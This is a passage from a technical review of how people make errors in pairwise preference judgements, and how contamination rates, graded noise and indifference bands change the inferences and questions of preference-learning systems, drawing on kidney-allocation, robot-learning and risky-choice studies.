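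Preferences may also change gradually rather than suddenly. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe a person whose underlying parameters drift over time and whose answers also contain random error. Answers from sessions close together in time should then agree more often than answers from sessions far apart.

The method assumes that preferences stay fixed within a session. If someone who is torn changes their mind partway through, the model counts the change as an error. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* examines this problem using simulated people, some of whose true preferences could change within a session. Memory creates the opposite problem, because someone who remembers and repeats their first answer will look more certain than they are. The model would then underestimate their error rate and attribute too many of the reversals between sessions to changed preferences.

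### How often people reverse judgements about kidneys

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions appeared in every session. The order of the patients and their attributes varied to make the repeats harder to recognise. The larger of the two studies had 52 participants in the final analysis and showed each repeated question twice per session.

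On three questions where nearly everyone agreed, participants picked their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three controversial questions, they did so 86–88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six questions the same way every time.

Contamination at a constant rate cannot explain this gap, because 99% consistency on the easy questions limits λ to about 2%. The study had also removed most of the likely sources of contamination. It excluded sessions in which people failed an attention check, and a pop-up asked participants to confirm each choice, which they took back less than 2% of the time. Accidental clicks should not take longer than considered choices, but the unusual answers to controversial questions were slower, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with nine or ten for the usual ones.

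The results are more favourable to graded noise. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant and found that people were more consistent when their fitted scores for the two patients were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54 on the controversial questions. The conflict view predicts much the same pattern, because opposing reasons tend to bring the totals closer together. One of the easy questions also involved differences on all five attributes, but four of them favoured the same patient. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to hold d fixed while varying T, as in the last two rows of the renter's first table.

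Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two logistic models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs of patients, barely more than the 78% for models of two different people. Models of simulated people who applied a fixed rule without error agreed 89% of the time. The researchers took this gap as evidence that real participants changed how they decided. But random errors, which the simulated people didn't make, would also lower agreement. A fairer benchmark would be a simulated person with fixed weights and a realistic amount of graded noise.

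A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence. It found that 404 people who completed three to five sessions departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. These figures understate how random some people were, because someone who tossed a coin on all six showings of a question would still match their "usual" answer 66% of the time on average.

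The models fitted to different sessions also agreed less as the time between them grew. Drifting preferences would produce this pattern, whereas errors with a constant probability would not. The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.12, and was measured over at most two weeks. Some participants relied on fewer attributes in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been working out what they really thought, or may just have been tired. A system should follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but the choices alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

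Both studies repeated questions within and between sessions, as the true-and-error model requires. However, their consistency scores combine the two kinds of repeat, so readers can't tell from the scores how many reversals were mistakes.

### The case for keeping a band and a contamination rate

Defenders of simpler models can reply that most of this detail takes too many answers to learn. A model with five fixed attribute weights has five parameters per person. If the weights vary from answer to answer with a joint normal distribution, the model has five means, five variances and ten correlations. A system that asks ten questions cannot estimate all twenty for one person. According to *Individual true and error model*, accurate analysis of individuals requires large samples, and such experiments often involve several sessions of an hour or more.

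Conflict is simpler to model, since Flanigan and Si add only two thresholds. But some priorities need a different kind of question. Suppose someone is giving out two identical goods, each to either their cousin or a stranger. They put 90% of the weight on each person getting one and 10% on helping family. Asked only about the first good, they can't apply the equality priority, because it favours the cousin if the stranger will get the second good and the stranger if the cousin will. These reasons cancel out, so they choose the cousin to help family. They answer the same way about the second good, so the learner gives both to the cousin. That outcome scores 0.10 by the person's own weights, whereas one each would score 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of forced choices about such isolated cases can reveal the weight on equality. They suggest asking people to describe their priorities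 first, then using pairwise questions to estimate the weights.

If the goal is only to predict answers, a band plus a contamination rate may do just as well. Most of the reversals in the kidney studies happened when the fitted scores were close, as a soft band predicts. Flanigan and Si's simulations show little gain in learning speed from distinguishing torn people from indifferent ones, and an average loss of only 0.5% when undecided people toss a coin. Neither their work nor the two kidney studies compared a conflict or random-preference model with a band plus contamination on the same human answers, so it is unclear how much less accurate the simpler model is.

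The distinction between indifference and conflict matters more when a system has to act on the answers. If a renter is indifferent between two flats, an agent can pick whichever is available sooner. But if a doctor is torn over which of two patients should get a kidney, a system that treats this as indifference could choose the patient based on administrative convenience.

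## How the noise model changes what is inferred and what is asked next

The four views lead to different likelihoods, so for one person who has answered a handful of questions, the models can rank the options differently. The choice of model may matter less when results are averaged over many simulated decisions. In such averages, Guo and Sanner's system gave good recommendations to simulated users who did not follow its response model, and Flanigan and Si's learner lost only 0.5% when undecided people tossed a coin.

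### One answer under five models

Suppose a system considers five possible utility differences between A and B, namely −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and gives each a prior probability of 0.2. The person answers "A". The five models are:

- Noise-free: the person picks the better option, and tosses a coin if d = 0.
- Logistic: the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.
- Hard band: the person says "equal" if d is between −0.5 and 0.5, and never errs.
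- 10% flip: the noise-free person, except that one answer in ten comes out reversed.
- Rao–Kupper: β = 1 and ε = 0.5.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) treats the Rao–Kupper model as an ordered logit, a logistic model with two cut-offs, here −0.5 and 0.5.

| Model | Answer | d = −2 | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | Mean of d |
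|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | "A" | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Logistic | "A" | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Hard band | "A" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% flip | "A" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Rao–Kupper | "A" | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Hard band | "equal" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rao–Kupper | "equal" | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0 |

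After the answer "A", the probability that B is the better option is zero under two of the models, 8% under the 10% flip model and 16% under the logistic one. The flip model uses only the direction of the answer. The answer doesn't help distinguish a difference of 1 from a difference of 2, because the model assumes the person is equally reliable at both.

The inferences under the models differ most when the answer is "equal". Under the hard band, this answer proves that d is zero. Under Rao–Kupper, it only raises the probability that d is zero from 0.20 to 0.29, and it leaves a probability of 0.25 that one option or the other is better by 2. Both models have an ε of 0.5, but under Rao–Kupper the noise is wider than the band.

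### Ten answers that support opposite conclusions

Inferences under different noise models do not always converge as the number of answers grows. Suppose a renter values a minute at either £4 or £16, with equal prior probability, and answers ten questions. The last two columns give the utility of the flat they picked minus the utility of the one they turned down.

| Number of questions | The flat the renter picked | Difference at £4 a minute | Difference at £16 a minute |
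|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £60 cheaper, same commute | £60 | £60 |
| 4 | £100 cheaper, 10 minutes further | £60 | −£60 |
| 1 | £500 more expensive, 35 minutes closer | −£360 | £60 |

A value of £4 fits nine answers and conflicts with one by a large amount. A value of £16 fits six answers and conflicts with four, each by a small amount. The noise-free model rules out both values.

With β = 1/60 per pound, a £60 difference gives βd = 1 and a £360 difference gives βd = 6. The logistic model then favours £16 by 5.4 to 1. The four answers in the second row each favour £4 by 2.7 to 1, or 55 to 1 together, but the single choice of the expensive flat favours £16 by 296 to 1.

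Adding a contamination rate of λ = 0.1 reverses the conclusion. The four answers now favour £4 by 35 to 1, and the expensive choice favours £16 by only 13.6 to 1, because the mixture limits how far one contradictory answer can shift the odds. Together, they favour £4 by 2.5 to 1. The two systems would make opposite recommendations for the original pair of flats, and one of them would cost the renter £180 a month.

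The switch happens at a λ of about 2.5%, below which £16 is favoured. The near-unanimous answers to easy questions in the kidney study limited λ to about 2%, where the odds are only 1.2 to 1 for £16. This is so close to the switch that a developer would need a good estimate of λ to know which value to believe.

Fitting β doesn't remove the disagreement either. If each value of a minute gets its own best-fitting β, the logistic model favours £16 by only 1.1 to 1, because the large conflict can be explained by a renter who is generally imprecise. The model with λ = 0.1 favours £4 by 26 to 1, because the same answers can be explained by a very precise renter who made one slip.

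The obvious remedy is to repeat the question about the expensive flat. If the renter picks that flat again, the odds favour £16 over £4 under both models, by about 1,600 to 1 under the logistic model and 5.3 to 1 under the mixture, which allows for contamination. If the renter picks the cheaper flat the second time, the odds under the logistic model still favour £16 by 1.5 to 1, even though the renter has reversed the only answer that supported it over £4. Under the mixture, they favour £4 by 8.3 to 1.

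### What the wrong ε or λ does to the estimate

Suppose a person's answers follow the Rao–Kupper model with β = 1 and ε = 0.5. A system collects unlimited answers from this person and fits them using the correct β but a different ε. The table shows the utility difference the system would estimate for each of two pairs.

| Assumed ε | Learned d when the truth is 1 | Learned d when the truth is 3 |
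|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 4.47 |

If the indifference band is too wide, the model predicts many more "equal" answers than the system receives, and fitting it to those answers inflates the estimated utility differences. Small differences are inflated more than large ones, which distorts their ratios. Scaling every utility by the same factor would be harmless. The second difference is really three times the first, but the system estimates it as about twice as large. If one pair differs in rent and the other in commute, the estimated trade-off between rent and commute is wrong. The narrow band does less damage here, with an estimated ratio of 3.3.

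A system with plenty of data can avoid this by estimating ε. Many systems use no band. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), earlier work on ranking chatbots counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties improves reward learning, but it had no human-labelled data set with ties to test on, so its results can't show how wide a band real raters have.

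Errors in λ have a different pattern. The next table is again for unlimited answers and a known β of 1, but with forced choices and no band.

| True d | Learned d if λ is really 0.1 and the system assumes 0 | Learned d if λ is really 0 and the system assumes 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 2.65 | No finite value |

Ignoring contamination makes large differences look much smaller than they are. Assuming too much of it makes them look larger, and if the assumed rate is high enough, no finite difference fits the answers. For example, at d = 4 an attentive person picks the better option 98.2% of the time, but a model with λ = 0.1 allows at most 95%.

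Luo and colleagues found similar harm from overcorrection when they tested ways of detecting flipped labels. In one of their simulations, PLC-DPO caught nearly every flip, but only 30–37% of the labels it flagged were wrong, and it flagged 14–18% of the correct ones. Their own method mostly avoided reversing labels, because the harm from reversing a few correct ones outweighed the benefit of reversing a wrong one.

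Estimating λ from the data is safer than guessing, but the estimate comes out too low if it uses the same comparisons as the utility fit. A flexible utility fits some of the wrong labels, which then no longer look wrong. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) therefore fits a utility on four-fifths of its comparisons and estimates the flip probability on the rest. For language models trained on noisy rewards, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that errors in the estimated flip rates for positive and negative labels enter the correction as a multiplier, (1 − the sum of the two estimated rates) / (1 − the sum of the two true rates). If both true rates are 5% and both are estimated at 15%, the multiplier is 0.78.

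Setting the amount of noise slightly wrong may matter less than leaving out the kind of error people make. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people, some of them short-sighted, choosing sequences of actions. A learner that assumed ordinary graded noise inferred their goals very badly. In many cases, a learner that allowed for the right kind of irrationality did much better, even with the wrong value for its strength. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a small error in the model of the person can in principle cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Their examples are adversarial, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. Both studies concern learning from behaviour in general, so they support the point about pairwise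 answers only by analogy.

### Robots with unreliable teachers

The most direct tests come from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a robot or simulated agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward inferred from someone's choices between short clips. In B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, learners performed much better with "equal" answers than when 10% of answers were flipped. The benchmark also includes a simulated teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, one who skips pairs in which neither clip shows anything worthwhile, and one who gives more weight to the end of each clip.

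Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms often did badly even with the Bradley–Terry teacher, whose answers followed the model the algorithms assumed. Skipped pairs did little harm. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, the idea behind conservative DPO, and found that it did not help with wrong answers.

*RIME* (2024) explains that the "equal" teacher's indifference threshold was 10% of the agent's current average reward, scaled to the length of a clip. The threshold therefore rose as the agent improved, and the teacher treated larger differences as ties. A real teacher might do the opposite and notice finer differences once the agent has mastered the basics.

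These teachers made mistakes at a constant rate or according to the Bradley–Terry curve. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) lets the flip probability depend on the pair in other ways. It tests RIME, which reverses labels that disagree strongly with the current reward estimate. The table gives the final reward on two simulated walking and running tasks for some of the paper's conditions, averaged over five runs.

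| Which labels were wrong | Walker, 20% wrong | Walker, 40% wrong | HalfCheetah, 20% wrong | HalfCheetah, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 633 | 120 | 555 | 309 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 658 | 360 | 568 | 270 |
| Pairs that the learner scored almost equally | 674 | 113 | 455 | 2 |
| A mixture of the previous two | 660 | 170 | 508 | 0.04 |

Mistakes about clips with similar movements did no more harm than random mistakes in most of these conditions, and much less in one. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. Mistakes about pairs with nearly equal scores did severe harm on HalfCheetah at a 40% error rate, but not on Walker. The standard deviations often exceeded 100, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences.

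The errors in the third row fall on close pairs, as errors tend to under graded noise, but this does not show that graded noise is the most harmful kind. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person gets a close pair wrong at most half the time, whereas this simulated teacher got every one of the closest pairs wrong. Its answers were therefore consistently backwards where the learner was least sure. The simulation also used the learner's own scores to pick which pairs the teacher got wrong, and a human teacher could not see those scores, so it is a good stress test but a poor model of people.

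Li and colleagues studied a more natural source of errors by using vision-language models, AI systems that judge images, as teachers. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model got 46% of its answers wrong. The agent still reached a score of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's mistakes were about similar images, so the agent could still learn from the answers to clear-cut pairs. With the two larger models, which had error rates of 7% and 0.8%, random errors led to better scores than the models' own errors, though each of these conditions had only one run. On a harder task with a football, none of the teachers was good enough.

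Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not try to detect wrong labels. RIME did not come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on a four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against RIME. That result suggests that a method built for random flips can fail when the flips follow a pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses this problem in language-model training with a neural network that estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content. This added flexibility helps the model fit real errors, but it also makes the model more likely to treat genuine preferences as errors when its utility cannot represent them.

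### How much one answer can be worth

The response model also affects which question a system should ask next. One common measure of a question's value is its expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | utility).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's utility were known, averaged over the possible utilities. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer reliably but whose answer the system can't predict.

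A question with two possible answers gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. If 5% of answers are flipped, at least 0.29 bits of the uncertainty in each answer comes from noise, so the limit drops to 0.71 bits. In the earlier example, ten noise-free answers narrowed the value of a minute from a range of £20 to about two pence. With 5% of answers flipped, ten answers can narrow it to the equivalent of 14 pence at best, however well the system chooses its questions.

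For the example with five possible values of d, the question provides 1.52 bits of information under the hard band, 0.80 under the noise-free model, 0.42 with 10% flips, 0.30 under Rao–Kupper and 0.25 under the logistic model. Assuming a hard band instead of logistic noise would therefore cut the predicted time to finish to about a sixth.

The models also rank questions differently. Suppose again that a minute is worth either £4 or £16, with equal probability. The three questions below all separate these values at a break-even point of £10.

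| Flat A compared with flat B | Information under graded noise (bits) | Information with 5% flips (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| £10 cheaper, 1 minute further | 0.002 | 0.71 |
| £100 cheaper, 10 minutes further | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| £300 cheaper, 30 minutes further | 0.72 | 0.71 |

A system that models mistakes only as random flips has no reason to avoid the first question, even though a real renter might barely care about the answer. Under graded noise, the answer reveals almost nothing about the renter's preferences, and under a hard indifference band of £30 it reveals nothing, because the renter would say "equal" whichever value was right.

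### Why one popular method can ask about identical options

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in another common way to choose questions, called volume removal. It aims to eliminate as many candidate utilities as possible. For two options, it gives each question the score

1 − P("A")² − P("B")²,

where the probabilities are averages over all the candidate utilities. The score is highest, at one half, when both answers are equally likely.

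Two identical options achieve the maximum volume removal score. Every candidate utility predicts a coin toss, so each answer has a probability of one half and reveals nothing. An ideal question, to which half the candidates confidently predict "A" and the rest confidently predict "B", gets the same score. Information gain distinguishes the two questions. Both terms in its formula are one bit for identical options, so the gain is zero, while the second term is zero for the ideal question, so the gain is one bit. Bıyık and colleagues point out that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck at some other question before it finds the one with identical options.

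Near-identical options are a more realistic danger. In their example, a household robot is learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Choosing questions by information gain avoids this one only if the response model predicts that people find it hard. Under a constant flip probability, the robot would still rate it among the best available, as the renter's £10 question shows.

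The response model treats close questions as hard to answer. It uses the Bradley–Terry rule for forced choices and the Rao–Kupper model when people can answer "About Equal". With βε set to 1, the model predicts that answer 46% of the time when the options are equally good. In four simulated robot tasks, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal, with or without the "About Equal" option. Adding that option also reduced the number of wrong answers.

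Bıyık and colleagues then tested the method on people, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen which question. *Asking Easy Questions* reports that participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they could also tell the options apart more often when answering these questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

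This is good evidence against volume removal, but it doesn't test the band, because the human participants had to choose one of the two options, with no "About Equal" button. They were also asked to rank the relevant features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so other people's answers may be noisier.

### How far apart the two options should be

Graded noise leads a system to ask about very different options, but some researchers think such questions are hard to answer too. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which each person has an ideal point, such as a favourite shade of blue, and likes options less the further they are from it. With a constant noise level, a system tends to compare options that are far apart. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people have no common ground for comparing options that are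 too different, so they make the noise on each option grow with its squared distance from the ideal.

The best pair to ask about under this model lies on either side of the current estimate of the ideal point, at a moderate distance. The probability of an error depends only on the ratio between the two squared distances, so moving both options further away doesn't make the choice easier. Even if one option is exactly the person's ideal, the person sometimes picks the other, so accuracy has a ceiling, as it does in a contamination model, but for a different reason. The model assumes that very different options are hard to compare, which conflicts with the Bradley–Terry rule for any pair with a large utility difference.

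To choose its next question, a system also has to estimate how reliable the answer will be. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which learns what vibrations a person likes, assumes one fixed noise level when it compares possible questions, because the person's confidence isn't known in advance. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), noisier answers increased the number of questions needed, but also gave well-chosen questions a larger advantage over random ones.

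### Questions that double as recommendations

Information gain counts anything the system learns about the person's utility, even if it makes no difference to the final recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier instead value a question by how much the answer should improve that recommendation. They compare a pair's value as a recommendation, which is the expected utility of whichever option the person takes, with its value as a question, which is the expected utility of the best option the system could recommend after hearing the answer. That option might not be in the pair.

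If people make no errors, the best pair to recommend is provably also the best pair to ask about. The same holds with a constant probability of error, although the best set may then contain fewer options than the system is allowed to show. This saves much computation, because evaluating a pair as a recommendation does not require working out what to recommend after each possible answer.

Under logistic noise the result is only approximate, but they put a limit on the loss. If one option is better by z, the expected cost of choosing between them with logistic noise is

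z / (1 + exp(βz)).

Mistaken answers do little harm when the options are nearly as good as each other, and they are rare when one option is much better. The expected loss is greatest when βz is about 1.28, where the person errs 22% of the time, and it never exceeds 0.279/β. When used as a question, the best pair to recommend falls short of the best question by at most this amount. For the renter with a β of 1/60 per pound, that is £17 a month.

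In one worked example, the best question changes only under strong logistic noise. The example has five options, each with two attributes, and a single unknown weight between zero and one. The same pair is the best question with no noise, with a 10% error rate, and under mild logistic noise, where it ties with another pair. Asking it improves the expected utility of the recommendation by 0.124, 0.091 and 0.112 respectively. With ten times as much logistic noise, a more contrasting pair becomes the best question. It improves expected utility by only 0.020, which is still twice the improvement from the original pair.

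In simulations with 187 rental apartments, Viappiani and Boutilier chose sets of three options as though people made no errors, then simulated answers with logistic noise. Their main method found the best apartment after about five rounds with low noise and 12 with high noise. Taking the noise into account when choosing the questions did not improve the results. On a larger set of Boston housing data with high noise, the method occasionally settled on a worse option and stayed there.

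*Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* (2018) simulated observers in perception experiments, with and without lapses (random responses). Without lapses, a model that allowed for them learned about as well as one that did not, and adaptive selection achieved in 50–60 trials what random selection achieved in 100. But when 20% of responses were lapses, adaptive selection failed if the model assumed there were none.

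The two studies are consistent because they used the wrong response model for different tasks. Viappiani and Boutilier ignored the noise only when choosing questions, and interpreted the answers with the correct model. In the other study, the lapse-free observer model was wrong for both tasks. A system can therefore save effort by choosing questions with a simple model, provided that it interprets the answers with one that allows for mistakes.

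## Do people still err when one option is clearly better?

In the example with ten answers, the system recommended a different flat once λ rose above about 2.5%. A developer therefore needs to know how often people pick a clearly worse option. Under graded noise, these mistakes almost vanish as the utility difference grows, while under a contamination model they level off (at λ/2 if stray answers split evenly).

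Anyone can click the wrong button, so even when one option is clearly better, the error rate is unlikely to be exactly zero. Researchers disagree about whether this rate is high enough to matter and whether it is the same for everyone.

### Why close questions cannot reveal the floor

When d is small, the contamination model gives approximately

P("A") ≈ ½ + (1 − λ)βd/4.

Only the product (1 − λ)β affects the answers, so a precise person who sometimes clicks at random behaves almost exactly like an attentive person who is slightly less precise. The table compares two such people, and its last column gives the number of independent answers needed for their error rates to differ by two standard errors.

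| d | Error rate, β = 1 and λ = 0.1 | Error rate, β = 0.9 and λ = 0 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 28.9% | 92,000 |
| 2 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 2,200 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 2.7% | 160 |
| 6 | 5.2% | 0.4% | 90 |

With a realistic amount of data, only questions whose options differ greatly in utility can separate λ from β. A system that chooses its questions to learn about the utility will rarely ask these, because it can already predict the answers. It therefore has to reserve some questions for measuring λ.

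### How to look for errors on easy questions

The most direct test is to offer a dominated option, such as the more expensive of two otherwise identical flats. Choosing it is a mistake for anyone who prefers lower rent, so researchers can count errors without estimating a utility. But they need many answers, because if someone makes no errors in n questions, the 95% upper limit on their flip probability is about 3/n. Even 60 correct answers are compatible with a flip probability of 5%.

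Survey designers often use attention checks for a similar purpose. Some checks tell people which answer to pick. These test whether people read the question, but not whether they can compare two options. With two possible answers, a single check catches half of the people who click at random, while four checks catch 94%. Removing the people who fail also lowers λ in the remaining data. The kidney study's limit of about 2% came after this kind of screening, so it may be too low for an unscreened survey.

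Asking the same question twice reveals inconsistency even when nobody knows the right answer. People who choose between the same two gambles twice commonly reverse 15–30% of their choices, which corresponds to error rates of 8–18% if their preferences stay the same. These rates are averages over close and easy questions, so the error rate when one option is clearly better could be much lower.

Plotting the error rate against the estimated d uses all the questions, but errors in the estimates can create a false floor. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the system estimates that βd = 6, but the true values are spread around 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The average error rate is then 1.4% instead of 0.25%, because most of the mistakes come from the few pairs whose options are much closer in value than estimated. A real floor would remain at even larger estimated differences.

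Another method is to fit both models to some of the answers and compare their log-likelihoods on the rest. At βd = 6, a model with λ = 0.1 scores about 0.05 nats lower than the Bradley–Terry model on each correct answer and about 3 nats higher on each wrong one, so it predicts better if more than one answer in 61 is wrong. This comparison has little power if the options in every held-out question are close in value.

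A researcher can also test whether λ is zero. Moffatt and Peters studied how well three classical tests do this. Because λ can't be negative, its best estimate is exactly zero in about half of large samples without trembles. This lowers the usual 5% cut-off for the likelihood-ratio test, which uses twice the gain in log-likelihood, from 3.84 to 2.71. A significant result shows that the model fits better with trembles, but this could also happen because the utility function is wrong.

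Simulating new surveys from the fitted model can reveal that kind of problem. If the model is right, the simulated people should make about as many obvious mistakes as the real ones, spread across people and questions in the same way.

### Lapses in perception experiments

Psychophysicists have studied this problem closely because they can make a question easier by turning up a light or a sound. Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill (2001), in *The Psychometric Function*, simulated observers who occasionally lapsed and found that a fitted curve can be badly biased if it assumes lapses never happen.

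In preference surveys, the size of this bias depends on the choice of questions. Suppose a person has β = 1 and λ = 0.1, and answers equal numbers of questions with d = 1, 2, 4 and 6. Even with unlimited answers, a Bradley–Terry fit estimates β as only 0.64, because it must also fit the 5% error rate on the easiest questions. If the survey includes only the questions with d = 1 and d = 2, the estimate is 0.85. Measuring the error floor therefore requires easy questions, but including them increases the bias in a model that ignores the floor.

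Wichmann and Hill recommended estimating the lapse rate within a narrow range, such as 0–6%. In 2012, Nicolaas Prins repeated their simulations and confirmed that ignoring lapses causes bias, but found that their remedy left much of that bias in place. A typical experiment has too few easy trials to estimate the lapse rate accurately. Someone with a 5% lapse rate has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 very easy trials. The estimate then depends on harder trials, where a lapse looks the same as an ordinary error.

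Prins's solution was to include a stimulus so strong that any error must be a lapse. Including a dominated option in a preference survey also reveals lapses, provided people notice that it is dominated.

### Constant and graded errors in choices between gambles

Economists began comparing these error models in the 1990s because they needed one to test theories of risky choice. In *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, Harless and Camerer (1994) analysed 23 data sets containing several thousand choices, assuming that everyone makes a mistake with the same probability e on every question.

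Suppose expected utility theory implies that a person should take the safer gamble in both of two related questions or in neither. If errors occur at a constant rate e, the patterns "safe, risky" and "risky, safe" should each appear with probability e(1 − e), whatever share of people truly prefer safety. If one pattern is much more common than the other, the theory has failed. Earlier tests usually just counted consistent answers and ignored any pattern in the inconsistent ones.

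Graded noise changes this conclusion. If someone prefers the safe gamble with βd = 2 in the first question and 0.5 in the second, they answer "safe, risky" 33% of the time and "risky, safe" only 7% of the time. They follow expected utility theory apart from noise, but under the constant-error test, this imbalance would count as evidence against the theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also describe this danger.

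In the same year, John Hey and Chris Orme published an experiment that they analysed with graded errors instead. Eighty people answered the same 100 questions about gambles on two occasions several days apart, with the questions reordered and left and right swapped the second time. After each session, participants played out one of their choices for real money.

In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) fitted both error models to each person's answers, using nine theories of how people value gambles. After a penalty for extra parameters, a constant-error model fitted best for 60 of the 80 people in the first session, 56 in the second and 49 when the sessions were combined. In about half of these cases, the best-fitting model used one theory, in which people distort probabilities in a particular way.

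These wins do not show that most people have constant errors. With expected utility as the theory, graded errors fitted 46 people better in the combined data, and constant errors fitted 34 better. With the crude theory that people pick the gamble with the highest average payout, constant errors fitted 52 people better, and graded errors fitted 28 better. This is probably because constant error can account for choices that a poor utility predicts wrongly, as contamination did in the basement example.

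Carbone and Hey also tested whether one error model consistently ranked above the other across the nine theories. In the combined data, graded errors ranked significantly higher for 32 people and constant errors for 21, when chance would produce about four such results in total. They concluded that no single error model suits everyone. The test probably exaggerates the differences between people because it treats the nine theories as independent evidence, although many are variations on expected utility fitted to the same answers.

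The comparison has a further problem for people who used the "equal" answer. The constant-error formula gives the probability of a wrong answer without distinguishing between the two possible wrong answers, whereas the graded model gives a separate probability for each of the three answers. If someone gives 12 wrong answers, and the two wrong answers were equally likely each time, this omission raises the constant-error log-likelihood by 8.3 nats, while the penalty for an extra parameter is only one nat. A smaller bias works in the opposite direction, because the search method Carbone and Hey used for constant error could miss the best fit.

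Neither model represents a person who usually errs less as the gap between the options grows, but who also slips occasionally whatever the gap. Such a person could look like either type, depending on which questions they answered and where they slipped.

Carbone and Hey discuss a theory by Steven Shugan that might explain a constant error rate. In this theory, people keep comparing two options until the chance of a mistake falls below an acceptable level, so they spend longer on close questions and end up equally accurate on all of them. The objection is that people would need to know the utility difference to decide how long to think, and if they knew that, they would already know which option they preferred.

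A person could instead stop once the evidence for one option reaches a fixed lead, which doesn't require knowing d. Suppose the evidence grows by d per second on average, with random variation of variance s² per second, and the person answers when the lead reaches a. Their error rate is then

1 / (1 + exp(2ad/s²)),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a/s². Careful thinking of this kind produces graded errors, so a floor needs another cause, such as a slip or a lapse in attention.

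### Trembles become rarer with practice

*A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared graded noise, random preferences and trembles, alone and in combination. The data came from two samples of 46 people, who each answered 90 questions about gambles. The best-fitting model combined random preferences with a tremble, and trembles became less frequent as people gained experience.

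The random-preference model cannot explain even one dominated choice without trembles, so the support for trembles is partly built into the model. The graded-noise model predicts many more dominated choices than people make. We would expect this gap if people can easily see that one gamble is better in every respect, even when the difference in value, d, is small. The evidence on dominated choices therefore supports a low error rate on obvious questions, but not the idea that all mistakes depend only on d.

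A system that asks only ten questions gets people's least practised answers, so a tremble rate averaged over a 90-question experiment may be too low for it. If λ falls from 10% to 2% during a survey, an answer that contradicts a βd of 6 lowers the log-likelihood by 2.95 nats at the start and 4.39 at the end. The same answer is therefore stronger evidence about the person's values when it comes later. But fatigue may counteract practice in a long survey, so developers should not assume that λ keeps falling.

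### What 253 Danes did with four obvious questions

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reanalysed 7,928 choices by a representative sample of 253 Danes. Each person answered either 24 or 40 questions about gambles, divided into four blocks. The last question in each block offered two certain amounts, such as 3,850 and 2,000 kroner, so anyone who likes money should pick the larger one.

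Keffert and Schweizer fitted five models, four with additive noise and one with random preferences, and included a flip probability in each. When they fitted one set of parameters to everyone, the estimated flip probability was between 2.6% and 5.1%, with standard errors of about one percentage point. This is equivalent to a λ of 5–10%.

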